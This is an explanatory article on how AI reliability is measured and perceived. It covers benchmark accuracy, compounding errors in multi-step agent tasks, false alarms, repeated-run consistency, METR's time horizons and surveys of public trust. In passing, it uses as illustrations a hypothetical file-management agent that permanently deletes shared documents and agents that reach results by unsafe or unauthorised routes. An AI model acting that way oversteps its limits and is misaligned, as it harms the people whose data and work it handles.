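# How reliable people expect AI to be, and how often it fails in use

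## What accuracy, failure rate and reliability mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems read documents, answer questions, write software and increasingly act on their users' behalf, and all of them get some of that work wrong. A system's reliability is, roughly, how dependably it does its job in use. Most of the figures the public sees measure something narrower, which is the share of a fixed set of tasks that the system got right when its developer tested it. How well that share predicts a user's experience depends on the details of the test, which buyers often don't see. The study of AI reliability draws on reliability engineering, which developed around aircraft, reactors and railways, and on psychology, because people who use a machine have their own ideas about how often it fails.

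### An invoice reader that is "98% accurate"

Imagine a company buys a tool that reads images of suppliers' invoices and enters the supplier's name, the date, the total and the bank account number in the company's payment system. Its maker advertises it as "98% accurate". Researchers have tested many real tools like this one, and their results show that a buyer would still have a lot to ask.

An AI model's accuracy depends on which documents it is tested on. Berghaus, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing*, ran eight AI models on three public collections of documents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight, got 96.5% of fields right on clean, computer-generated invoices, 92.7% on scanned invoices with stamps and handwriting, and 87.5% on scanned shop receipts. A vendor could honestly advertise any of those numbers. Scores can fall much further.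 Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained small models on synthetic American-style bank cheques and then tested them on Indian-style ones. One model fell from 0.983 to 0.593 on F1, a score between 0 and 1 that penalises both missed values and wrongly supplied ones. It fell because every cheque in the training set bore the year 2024, and the model returned the same date, 06/05/2024, for all 400 Indian cheques.

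Measured accuracy also depends on the answer key and the scoring rule. People write answer keys and sometimes make mistakes in them. Berghaus and colleagues found that one of their keys used two different names for the same field in 14 samples, and corrected it before scoring. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the key exactly after they standardized dates and spaces. A comma in place of a decimal point, which can matter a good deal in an order, counted as an error. A more lenient rule could have produced a higher figure from the same outputs.

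A buyer also needs to know whether the 98% refers to fields or whole invoices. The best model that Patel and colleagues tested scored 0.985 across four fields, but it read all four correctly on only 88.9% of cheques. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model since superseded, the two figures were 0.928 and 41.7%. The ranking can also change with the unit. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, working from the image alone, scored lower than GPT-5 on fields but read more whole cheques correctly (45.4%). Someone paying bills usually needs the whole document to be right, because one wrong digit in the account number can send the money elsewhere.

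The buyer also can't tell whether the maker ran the test once or many times. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, illustrate the problem with an airline's customer-service system that approves a refund request on three attempts and denies the identical request on two. Suppose one invoice reader always fails on the same 2% of invoices, say those from a supplier with an odd layout, while another has a one-in-fifty chance of misreading any invoice. Both are 98% accurate. The accounts department can learn to work around the first reader's errors, but it can't predict which invoices the second will misread.

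Finally, it matters what happens when the tool is wrong. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work at the Singapore bank OCBC, write in *Perception, Layout, and Validation* that a wrong value that goes through unreviewed is a financial or compliance error, while a correct value sent to a human for review takes a little time. Some errors are also worse than others. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management systems that each succeed on 80% of tasks. One sometimes misnames a folder, and the other has permanently deleted shared documents. A manager would not treat the two as interchangeable, even though their accuracy is the same.

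### Accuracy, failure rate, reliability

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a marking rule, which developers and researchers use to score and compare AI systems. *Accuracy* is the share of cases in a stated test set that a system gets right, so it depends on which cases the set contains. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that evaluators should pair every accuracy measurement with a realistic test set that represents expected use, and with details of the method. A later report for NIST, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The two can differ meaningfully,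 and evaluators have to calculate them differently. The maker of the invoice tool measured benchmark accuracy, but the buyer wants to know how the tool will perform on invoices nobody has tested yet. If its suppliers' invoices look nothing like those in the test set, even generalized accuracy won't measure that.

A *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by the amount of use, measured in a stated unit such as answers, tasks, miles or days. A count alone doesn't show how often a system fails, because ten misread invoices could be 20% of fifty or 0.02% of fifty thousand. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) illustrates this with data from four companies whose self-driving test cars dropped out of autonomous mode a total of 479 times on Californian roads. The companies' ranking changes when the counts are adjusted for the miles each company drove.

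*Reliability* is how dependably a system does its job over repeated use under stated conditions. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) notes that the term has no standard meaning across industries. Most definitions still share a core. NIST adopts the definition in an international standard, under which a reliable item does what is required of it, without failing, for a set period and in set conditions. Engineers commonly express this as a probability. Both forms take account of time and conditions, which a single test score does not.

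The circumstances, or *operating conditions*, are the users, inputs, tools and setting that a reliability claim covers. Pan and colleagues hold that such a claim is valid only if it clearly defines failure, specifies a range of operating conditions, and is backed by documented evidence. They add that the evidence goes out of date. If the maker of the invoice tool swaps in a new model, or the company starts buying from abroad, last year's results may no longer support the claim.

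Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the engineers' definition suits newer AI systems. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that it transfers directly to *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a browser or a database. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as failure. Its users can ask for almost anything, so there is no fixed stream of demands over which to calculate a rate. The software around it also keeps changing. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure several aspects of behaviour separately, including consistency between runs and the severity of errors, and offer these as working measures until the theory is better developed. Pan and colleagues are more optimistic about the old methods, provided that engineers widen "failure" to cover things like unauthorised actions and privacy breaches. The invoice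 reader is an easier case because its job is narrow, the right answer is usually printed on the page, and the company can count invoices.

### Two kinds of error, and a tool's own confidence

Suppose the tool also flags invoices that look fraudulent. Its *sensitivity* is the share of fraudulent invoices that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of genuine invoices that it does not flag. The *base rate* is the share of all incoming invoices that are fraudulent. A single accuracy figure combines all three. Where fraud is rare, a tool that never flagged anything would have very high accuracy but detect no fraud. This is one reason NIST lists false positive and false negative rates among the things an accuracy measure should consider.

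Many tools also attach a confidence score to each answer. *Calibration* is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a tool is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the fields it marks "90% sure" are correct. *Discrimination* is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A tool can have one without the other. If the invoice reader is right on 98% of fields and marks every field "98% sure", it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a clerk decide which fields to check.

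Jin and colleagues measured discrimination on invoices and advertising order forms, using two recent models. Their statistic is the chance that a randomly chosen correct value has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' stated confidence scored between 55% and 74%, depending on the model and the documents. As a result, when the researchers allowed at most 10% errors among automatically approved fields, signals from the models alone were enough to approve no more than 7% of fields. A separate layer of checks was enough to approve between 49% and 72%. These checks covered the legibility of the image, the position of the value on the page, simple rules such as net plus tax equalling gross, and whether a second model agreed.

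### What "expecting AI to be perfect" can mean

People who say that the public expects AI to be perfect may mean any of three things. They may mean that users predict the tool will be right. Researchers can measure this by asking for a *predicted error rate*, which is how often a person thinks an AI system will be wrong. They may instead mean that users demand that the tool be right, whatever they believe about its actual record. The *accepted error rate* measures this demand as how often a person says an AI system may be wrong and still be used. Or they may mean that users act on the output without checking it. *Reliance* is the general word for acting on an AI system's output, whatever one says about trusting it.

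The accounts department could easily contain someone who fits each description and neither of the others.

- A bookkeeper believes the tool practically never errs. She would happily keep it if it made as many mistakes as the temp it replaced, and she compares every total with the paper invoice anyway, because the auditors require it. She makes the prediction only.
- The finance director assumes the tool gets several invoices wrong each week. He thinks software that moves money should make no mistakes at all, so he has staff verify every payment. His is the demand without the prediction or the behaviour.
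- A clerk with four hundred invoices to clear by Friday expects some to be wrong, regards a few errors as tolerable, and approves the whole batch unread. Only her behaviour looks like faith in a perfect machine.

So evidence about one of these senses does not settle the others. If a survey asked people in this office whether AI makes mistakes, the clerk would count as a sceptic, but her employer's bank account would show something different.

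Relying on AI output without checking it can also be reasonable. Checking costs money, and the system Jin and colleagues built is designed to let a bank skip the check on some fields, at an error rate it has chosen in advance. The accepted error rate can also reasonably differ for the same tool in different jobs. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may make a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but "an unacceptable autonomous system". The finance director's accepted error rate of zero looks severe for a tool that drafts entries, but less so for one that sends payments overnight.

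### Why ordinary software encourages the expectation

People base this prediction partly on long experience with other programs. A spreadsheet that adds up a column correctly today will add up the same column correctly tomorrow. Ordinary software has bugs, but a bug generally recurs in the same way when the program gets the same input in the same state, so a programmer can find and fix it. Someone who has seen a calculator work a hundred times has good reason not to check its next answer.

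That habit is less justified with *large language models*, AI systems trained on text to produce text, such as those behind chatbots. They write in tokens, each a word or part of one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random, favouring the more probable ones. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. Above zero, the same question can produce different answers. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which in theory removes the variation.

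In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test in which a large open model was sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. The differences came from rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly, and the order depended on how many other requests the server was handling at that moment. When the researchers rewrote the relevant routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts came out identical, but a batch of work on a smaller model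 took 42 seconds instead of 26. Variation between runs is therefore partly an engineering choice, and a buyer can ask about it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has warned developers in its documentation that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic".

Both birthplaces are correct, and a lot of variation is equally harmless. Some is useful, since a brainstorming tool would be poor if it produced the same list every time. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that in models that reason at length before answering, a tiny rounding difference near the start can change the reasoning that follows and affect accuracy.

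Repeatable output can still be wrong. Jin and colleagues ran each document through the models five times and found that agreement between runs predicted correctness no better than the models' stated confidence did, because the models often returned the same wrong value every time.

The errors are also hard to see. A conventional program that cannot process its input will often crash, show an error message or leave a field blank. Patel and colleagues tested five commercial systems on 750 cheques. None returned a malformed record, yet even the best system got all four fields right on fewer than half of the cheques. Berghaus and colleagues found that common mistakes in bank account numbers came from confusing a zero with the letter O or U, which is easy to miss in a long string of characters. Errors in prose may be even harder to notice, because a language model writes false sentences as smoothly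 as true ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this fluency may contribute to over-trust, and say the question still needs long-term studies of users.

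## How a high accuracy figure can go with frequent failure

Suppose the invoice reader is 98% accurate in the most generous sense, so that it gets every field right on 98 invoices out of 100 and the company's invoices are no harder than those in the maker's test. If the company receives 500 invoices a day, about 10 of them (500 × 0.02) will still go into the payment system with a mistake, or 2,500 over a year of 250 working days. If the errors fall at random, the chance of a day without an error is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. The advertised accuracy would be true even though staff would see the tool fail practically every day.

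The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the volume, so a more reliable tool can produce more errors if people give it more work. If the maker halves the failure rate to 1% and the company responds by sending the tool 2,000 invoices a day, the accounts department will have 20 errors a day to find instead of 10. The same calculation applies on a much larger scale to Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results.

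### When every step has to succeed

The result is worse if the 98% refers to individual fields rather than whole invoices. If each invoice has 12 fields and errors are independent, the chance that all 12 are right is 0.98¹², or 78%, so about 108 of the day's 500 invoices will contain at least one mistake. To get 98% of whole invoices right, the tool would have to read 99.83% of fields correctly.

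If a job has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent handling a dispute with a supplier might have to find the order, open the contract, compare the prices, work out a credit, write to the supplier and record the outcome, each of which might take several smaller actions. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a 20-step job succeeds 0.95²⁰ of the time, which is 36%. To finish 95% of such jobs, the agent would need a success rate of 99.74% per step.

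The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often cluster. One crumpled scan can spoil half the fields on a page. At 98% accuracy per field, 120 of the 6,000 fields in the company's 500 invoices are wrong. If all 120 errors fell on the same ten unreadable invoices, 98% of invoices would be fully correct. If no invoice had more than one error, 76% would be fully correct. The formula's estimate of 78% is therefore near the bottom of the possible range. The buyer can find the actual share by counting the invoices that are fully correct.

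Clustering of errors helps when every part must succeed, but it hurts when one part is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose the company adds a second AI tool to check the first, and the checker misses one error in ten. If the two tools' errors are unrelated, only one of the ten bad invoices a day gets through. If both tools run on the same underlying model and misread the same smudged digits, all ten might. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and they advise engineers not to multiply the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently. They also point out that a stage that adds no new information only reprocesses what earlier stages had, and may lose details.

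The formula also leaves out the chance that an agent notices a mistake and tries again. If a check catches a failed step with probability c, and a second attempt then works with probability r, the step's chance of success rises from p to p + (1 − p) × c × r. If the 95% agent catches 80% of its failures and a retry is as likely to work as a first attempt, each step succeeds 98.8% of the time, and the 20-step job succeeds 79% of the time instead of 36%. If the agent tends to repeat the same mistake, so that only 30% of retries work, the job succeeds 46% of the time.

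Both c and r vary a lot. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read transcripts of failed attempts by older and newer models. The newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes, while the older ones tended to repeat actions that had not worked. The newer models still struggled in messier settings with no clear feedback, which makes sense because an agent can hardly correct an error that nothing in its surroundings reveals.

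Success also depends on the structure of the task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analyses 10,664 agent runs on artificial tasks of varying length, and finds that success falls geometrically as tasks get longer, much as pⁿ predicts. The rate of decline differed between types of task almost as much as between models. For every model, the decline was steepest in a type of task where one misapplied edit near the start invalidated everything after it, however well the model reasoned afterwards. A per-step success rate measured on one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to another kind, even for the same agent.

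### Why most alarms can be false

The tool also flags fraud, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 98%. The company processes 10,000 invoices, of which 1% are fraudulent. The tool flags 98 of the 100 fraudulent invoices and misses 2. It wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 genuine ones, which is 198. Of the 296 invoices it flags, only 98, about a third, are fraudulent.

The general formula for the share of alarms that are right is

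(sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

How often the tool's alarms are right depends largely on the base rate of fraud. They would be right 84% of the time if one invoice in ten were fraudulent, but less than 5% of the time if one in a thousand were. A vendor might test the tool on a collection that is half fraudulent, because that supplies plenty of examples of both kinds, and find that 98% of alarms are right. A buyer whose invoices are rarely fraudulent will see a much lower percentage, even though the tool works just as well as it did in the test.

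Overall accuracy is no help here, since the tool scores 98% and a program that never flags anything would score 99%.

The tool is still useful, though. An investigator who checks the flagged invoices will find fraud in one of every three, compared with one in a hundred if they picked invoices at random. Problems arise if someone treats each alarm as proof and freezes the supplier's payments, or if staff stop checking alarms because two out of three are false. A second test can help if its errors are unrelated to the first tool's. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag about 96 of the frauds again and only 4 of the genuine invoices. Rerunning the first tool might change nothing, since whatever triggered its alarms would still be there.

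### Two agents that both score 80%

Two measures distinguish a system that always fails on the same cases from one that fails at random. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Rabanser and colleagues describe pass@k as a measure of best-case capability and pass^k as a measure of strict consistency.

Two agents can both have an accuracy of 80% but differ in how consistent they are. Agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest. Agent B solves any task with probability 0.8, independently each time. The difference shows only when each task is run more than once. Over five runs, Agent B has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of solving a given task every time and about a 0.03% chance (0.2⁵) of failing it every time, whereas Agent A does one or the other on every task.

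| | Accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

Which agent is better depends on the work. If a programmer has an automatic test for correct solutions, they can run Agent B five times and keep any attempt that passes, which makes it nearly perfect. If a task runs unattended every night, Agent B will fail about one night in five, whatever the task is, while Agent A will never fail as long as the task is one it can do.

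Real agents fall somewhere in between. METR runs each task about six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025 and since superseded, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each run of the mixed tasks, its accuracy across all three groups was 50% and its pass^5 was about 34%. Calculating pass^5 from the average alone (0.5⁵) would give about 3%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a figure from Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. So raising an average score to the power k usually makes an agent look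 less consistent than it is, and measuring its actual consistency requires repeated runs.

### What a test without failures can prove

A tool may pass every test and still fail fairly often in use. If its true failure rate is f, the chance that it gets through n independent runs without failing is (1 − f)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on f at the value where this chance falls to 5%. That value is very close to 3/n, hence the name *rule of three*. After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. A tool that fails on average once in a hundred runs would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300.

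The limit is the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the test results, and the true rate may be much lower. Still, a short test can establish little. If a salesperson runs 20 invoices through the reader without an error, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%. To support a claim of 99.9% reliability, the maker needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, and 99.99% takes about 30,000.

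Independence is hard to achieve here too. If the 300 runs consist of 50 invoices read six times each, and the tool tends to give the same answer every time, the test is closer to 50 trials than to 300, and the upper limit on the failure rate is nearer 6%. The runs also have to resemble the real work, because a test on 3,000 clean invoices from domestic suppliers puts no limit on the failure rate for invoices from foreign suppliers.

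Evaluators rarely publish figures for very high reliability because it is hard to measure. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure confidently the length of task at which agents succeed 95% of the time. METR explains that a 99% figure would need many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure relates AI agents' success rates to the length of the task. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines each task's length as the average time of their successful attempts. It estimates the length of tasks without reliable timings. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to their success rates. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%, and its *80% time horizon*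 is the length at which that rate is 80%.

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours fails about half of the tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Handling more cases does not lengthen the horizon, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. According to METR's report, as relayed by the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which is the relevant figure for someone who needs an agent to be right four times in five.

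Newer models are too capable for METR's tasks to measure precisely. In March 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the interval is so wide because the model was near the limit of what the test could measure. METR also has few very long tasks, and many of its figures for how long they take humans are guesses. In May METR began warning that its existing tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and several stronger models have come out since.

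The full title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where success takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

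Even where METR has enough tasks, the exact time horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

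Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

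METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since they are self-contained and a computer can mark them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data OpenAI and Google have released about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam converted the estimates from a different index of model capability rather than using METR's own measurements, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but a gap of that size would be hard to explain by the conversion alone.

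### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggests that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. This is the chain formula again, with task length in place of the number of steps. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power t/T₅₀.

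The 50% horizon then works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice.

Under the model, the horizon for any other success rate p is T₅₀ × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5). The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, and the 99% horizon a seventieth. Each further nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. Using METR's seven-month doubling time, Ord calculated that agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after they reached 50%.

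METR fits a slightly different curve, in which the chance of success is 1 ÷ [1 + (t/T₅₀)^β] and β sets how steeply it falls. The two curves are much alike in the middle, where most of the data are, but differ at high success rates. The table shows how short a task must be for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours to reach higher success rates. The METR-type curve uses a β of 0.8, which makes the 80% horizon 5.7 times shorter than the 50% horizon, within the range that Kwa and colleagues found.

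| Success rate | Constant failure rate (Ord) | METR-type curve, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 80% | 39 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 1.7 minutes | 23 seconds |
| 99.9% | 10 seconds | about 1 second |

At 99% reliability, the two answers differ by a factor of more than four, and METR has too few very short tasks to choose between them. Even the 80% horizon depends partly on the shape of the curve. METR (2026) acknowledges that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon without getting worse at easy ones. Anyone who needs 99% reliability on a particular job will learn more by testing the model on that job a few hundred times than by extrapolating from a 50% horizon.

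### Does the failure rate really stay constant?

Ord offered the constant-failure-rate model as a rough pattern in one set of tasks. It fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer adjustable number. It fit some AI models better than others, and it didn't fit people. In METR's data, people succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply 25% at three hours, 6% at six and 0.4% at twelve. (Ord's paper gives 12.5% and 6.25% for the last two. Those figures halve the chance of success each time the task length doubles, but the model requires squaring it.) People actually succeeded more than 20% of the time at twelve hours. One explanation Ord considers is that people are better at repairing their earlier mistakes. Another is that the graph pools people of different ability.

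In January 2026 Fergus Hamilton fitted more flexible curves and found that the failure rate appeared to fall as tasks went on, slightly for AI agents and strongly for people. The next month Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate and concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If that were right, an agent's chance of finishing a long task would be higher than pⁿ.

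Zhao shows that the curves cannot support this conclusion, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks in a test carry a constant 1% chance of failure per minute and the other half a constant 20%. Lengthening the tasks from zero to one minute lowers the average success rate by about 10%. Lengthening them from ten minutes to eleven lowers it by only 3%, because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at ten minutes. The failure rate seems to fall, though it has not changed for any single task. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

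Differences between tasks can also explain the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If a tenth of METR's tasks were impossible for an agent, whatever their length, and Ord's constant failure rate held for the rest, its 50% horizon would be five times as long as its 80% horizon. That is in the middle of the range Kwa and colleagues reported, whereas a constant rate on every task would give a factor of three.

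Repeated runs can help to separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed four times in a row on a task as to succeed once on a task four times as long. The task length at which it has an even chance of four straight successes should therefore be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao reports that Alfredo Merlet Echavarría measured this on METR's data and found that it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. Results from repeated runs of the same task are more alike than a constant rate allows. This fits a pattern in which an agent solves a task either nearly always or nearly never, with a fairly quick change from one to the other as tasks get longer.

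Zhao's analysis weakly supports the same conclusion. The main tests didn't show a failure rate that clearly falls during a task for any model in METR's two data releases. For the five strongest models in the first release, the tests favoured a rising rate. In the second release, they did so for three of the five strong models that Zhao could test by comparing runs from different batches. But when Zhao compared all runs and kept only tasks with measured human times, the tests didn't favour a rising rate for any of the ten strong models. These results depend on the assumption, among others, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every task length, which METR's data can't confirm.

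A rising rate could have two explanations. An agent that has made a small mistake may become more likely to make another, in which case the simple chain formula would be too optimistic for long jobs. Or tasks that take people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for AI, which would mainly reflect the use of human time to measure difficulty. METR observes each task at only one length, so its data cannot distinguish the two. Zhao proposes stopping the same task at several points and running each shortened version repeatedly, deliberately inserting errors to see whether the agent recovers.

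## Surveys of how reliable people think AI is and how reliable they say it must be

An AI tool that misreads one invoice in fifty may badly surprise a clerk who thinks it works like a calculator, but it won't surprise one who expects it to misread one in five. Researchers have studied these expectations by asking people how often they think AI is wrong and how often it can be wrong and still be acceptable. Most polls address the first question only loosely, by asking how much people trust AI, and only a few have asked for numbers.

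### How far people say they trust AI

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 American adults by telephone how much of the time they could trust information generated by AI, and 21% said most or almost all of the time (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In November 2025, NORC, an American research organisation, asked 1,090 adults, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" Half had at least some trust (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026). In August 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 adults about one product, the AI-written summaries that search engines put above their results. *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports the answers of those who had come across the summaries.

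| | Most trusting answer | Second | Third | Least trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | almost all of the time: 3% | most of the time: 18% | only some of the time: 49% | hardly ever: 27% |
| NORC | a lot: 5% | some: 45% | not much: 31% | none at all: 19% |
| Pew Research Center | a lot: 6% | some: 47% | not much or none: 46% | |

The three polls differ little, though their results could be reported as a fifth of Americans trusting AI or as half of them trusting it. The total depends mostly on which middle answers the pollster counts as trust. If "only some of the time" counts as some trust, then 70% of Quinnipiac's respondents had some. The top answers are easier to interpret, and in all three polls between 3% and 6% of people chose the one closest to treating AI as always right.

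None of this is a predicted error rate. Someone who thinks a chatbot is right nine times in ten, but can't tell which answers are wrong, might reasonably say they trust it only some of the time. Respondents also may not have been thinking about chatbots, since Quinnipiac's interviewers had earlier described AI as technology that creates text and images and makes decisions. Someone who had just seen a faked video, for example, could report low trust for reasons unrelated to factual mistakes.

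Averages for all adults also include many people who never use AI tools. In NORC's poll, 80% of those who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in it, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of those who had never used it. Leaving out the people who had never used it, who made up 38% of the sample, raises the share with at least some trust from 50% to about 68%. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, which is plausible, but a single poll can't show which leads to the other. NORC also merged "some" and "a lot" when it compared these groups, so its figures don't show how many daily users trust AI enough that they might stop checking it.

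Trust is higher in some other countries than in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In it, 53% of employees said they trusted AI for work. The figure was between 40% and 48% in most of North America and Europe, and far higher in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Some of that difference comes from who answered, because the survey was online and its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general.

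### What people think the machine is doing

Asking people how they think a chatbot works may reveal more about the errors they expect than asking whether they trust it. In a poll by the Searchlight Institute, 45% of respondents thought that ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database. A database query normally returns the stored record or nothing, and repeating the query gives the same result. People who think ChatGPT works this way have little reason to expect a fluent but false answer, or a different answer to the same question an hour later. They might still tell a pollster that they don't trust AI, for example because they distrust whoever compiled the database.

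People who use AI daily don't seem to understand it much better than adults in general. A team led by Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 American adults in July 2026 and asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. On average, daily users judged 49% of the statements correctly, and all adults judged 48% correctly. If the only possible answers were "accurate" and "inaccurate", guessing would score about 50%.

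Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers report, concludes that using AI seems to raise confidence much faster than knowledge. But the report compares different people, and those comfortable with technology may have been both more confident and quicker to take up AI. The researchers also used quotas to recruit respondents from an online panel, so the sample is less certain to be representative than a random one. A low score also doesn't show whether someone expects too few errors from AI or too many, since a person who misunderstands how a language model works could be wrong in either direction.

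### The German survey that asked for numbers

The most direct evidence on predicted and accepted error rates comes from Germany. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) reports interviews with 3,086 people from a long-running household panel representative of the country's adults. The first questions were about Schufa, the agency whose credit scores help German landlords and lenders decide whom to accept. Respondents estimated how many of 100 insolvent people Schufa would wrongly rate as solvent, then gave the highest number they would find acceptable. They answered the same two questions about solvent people wrongly rated as insolvent.

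The interviewers then asked about three other assessments: whether a job applicant is suitable, whether an offender will commit another crime, and whether an insured person lives healthily. They told a random half of the respondents that a computer program made these assessments and the other half that a human expert did.

On average, people thought the algorithms got about one case in four wrong. Few believed that algorithms or experts performed perfectly. Respondents would accept error rates of only about 5% to 7%. The gap between the error rates they perceived and those they would accept was at least 14 percentage points in every domain and for both kinds of error.

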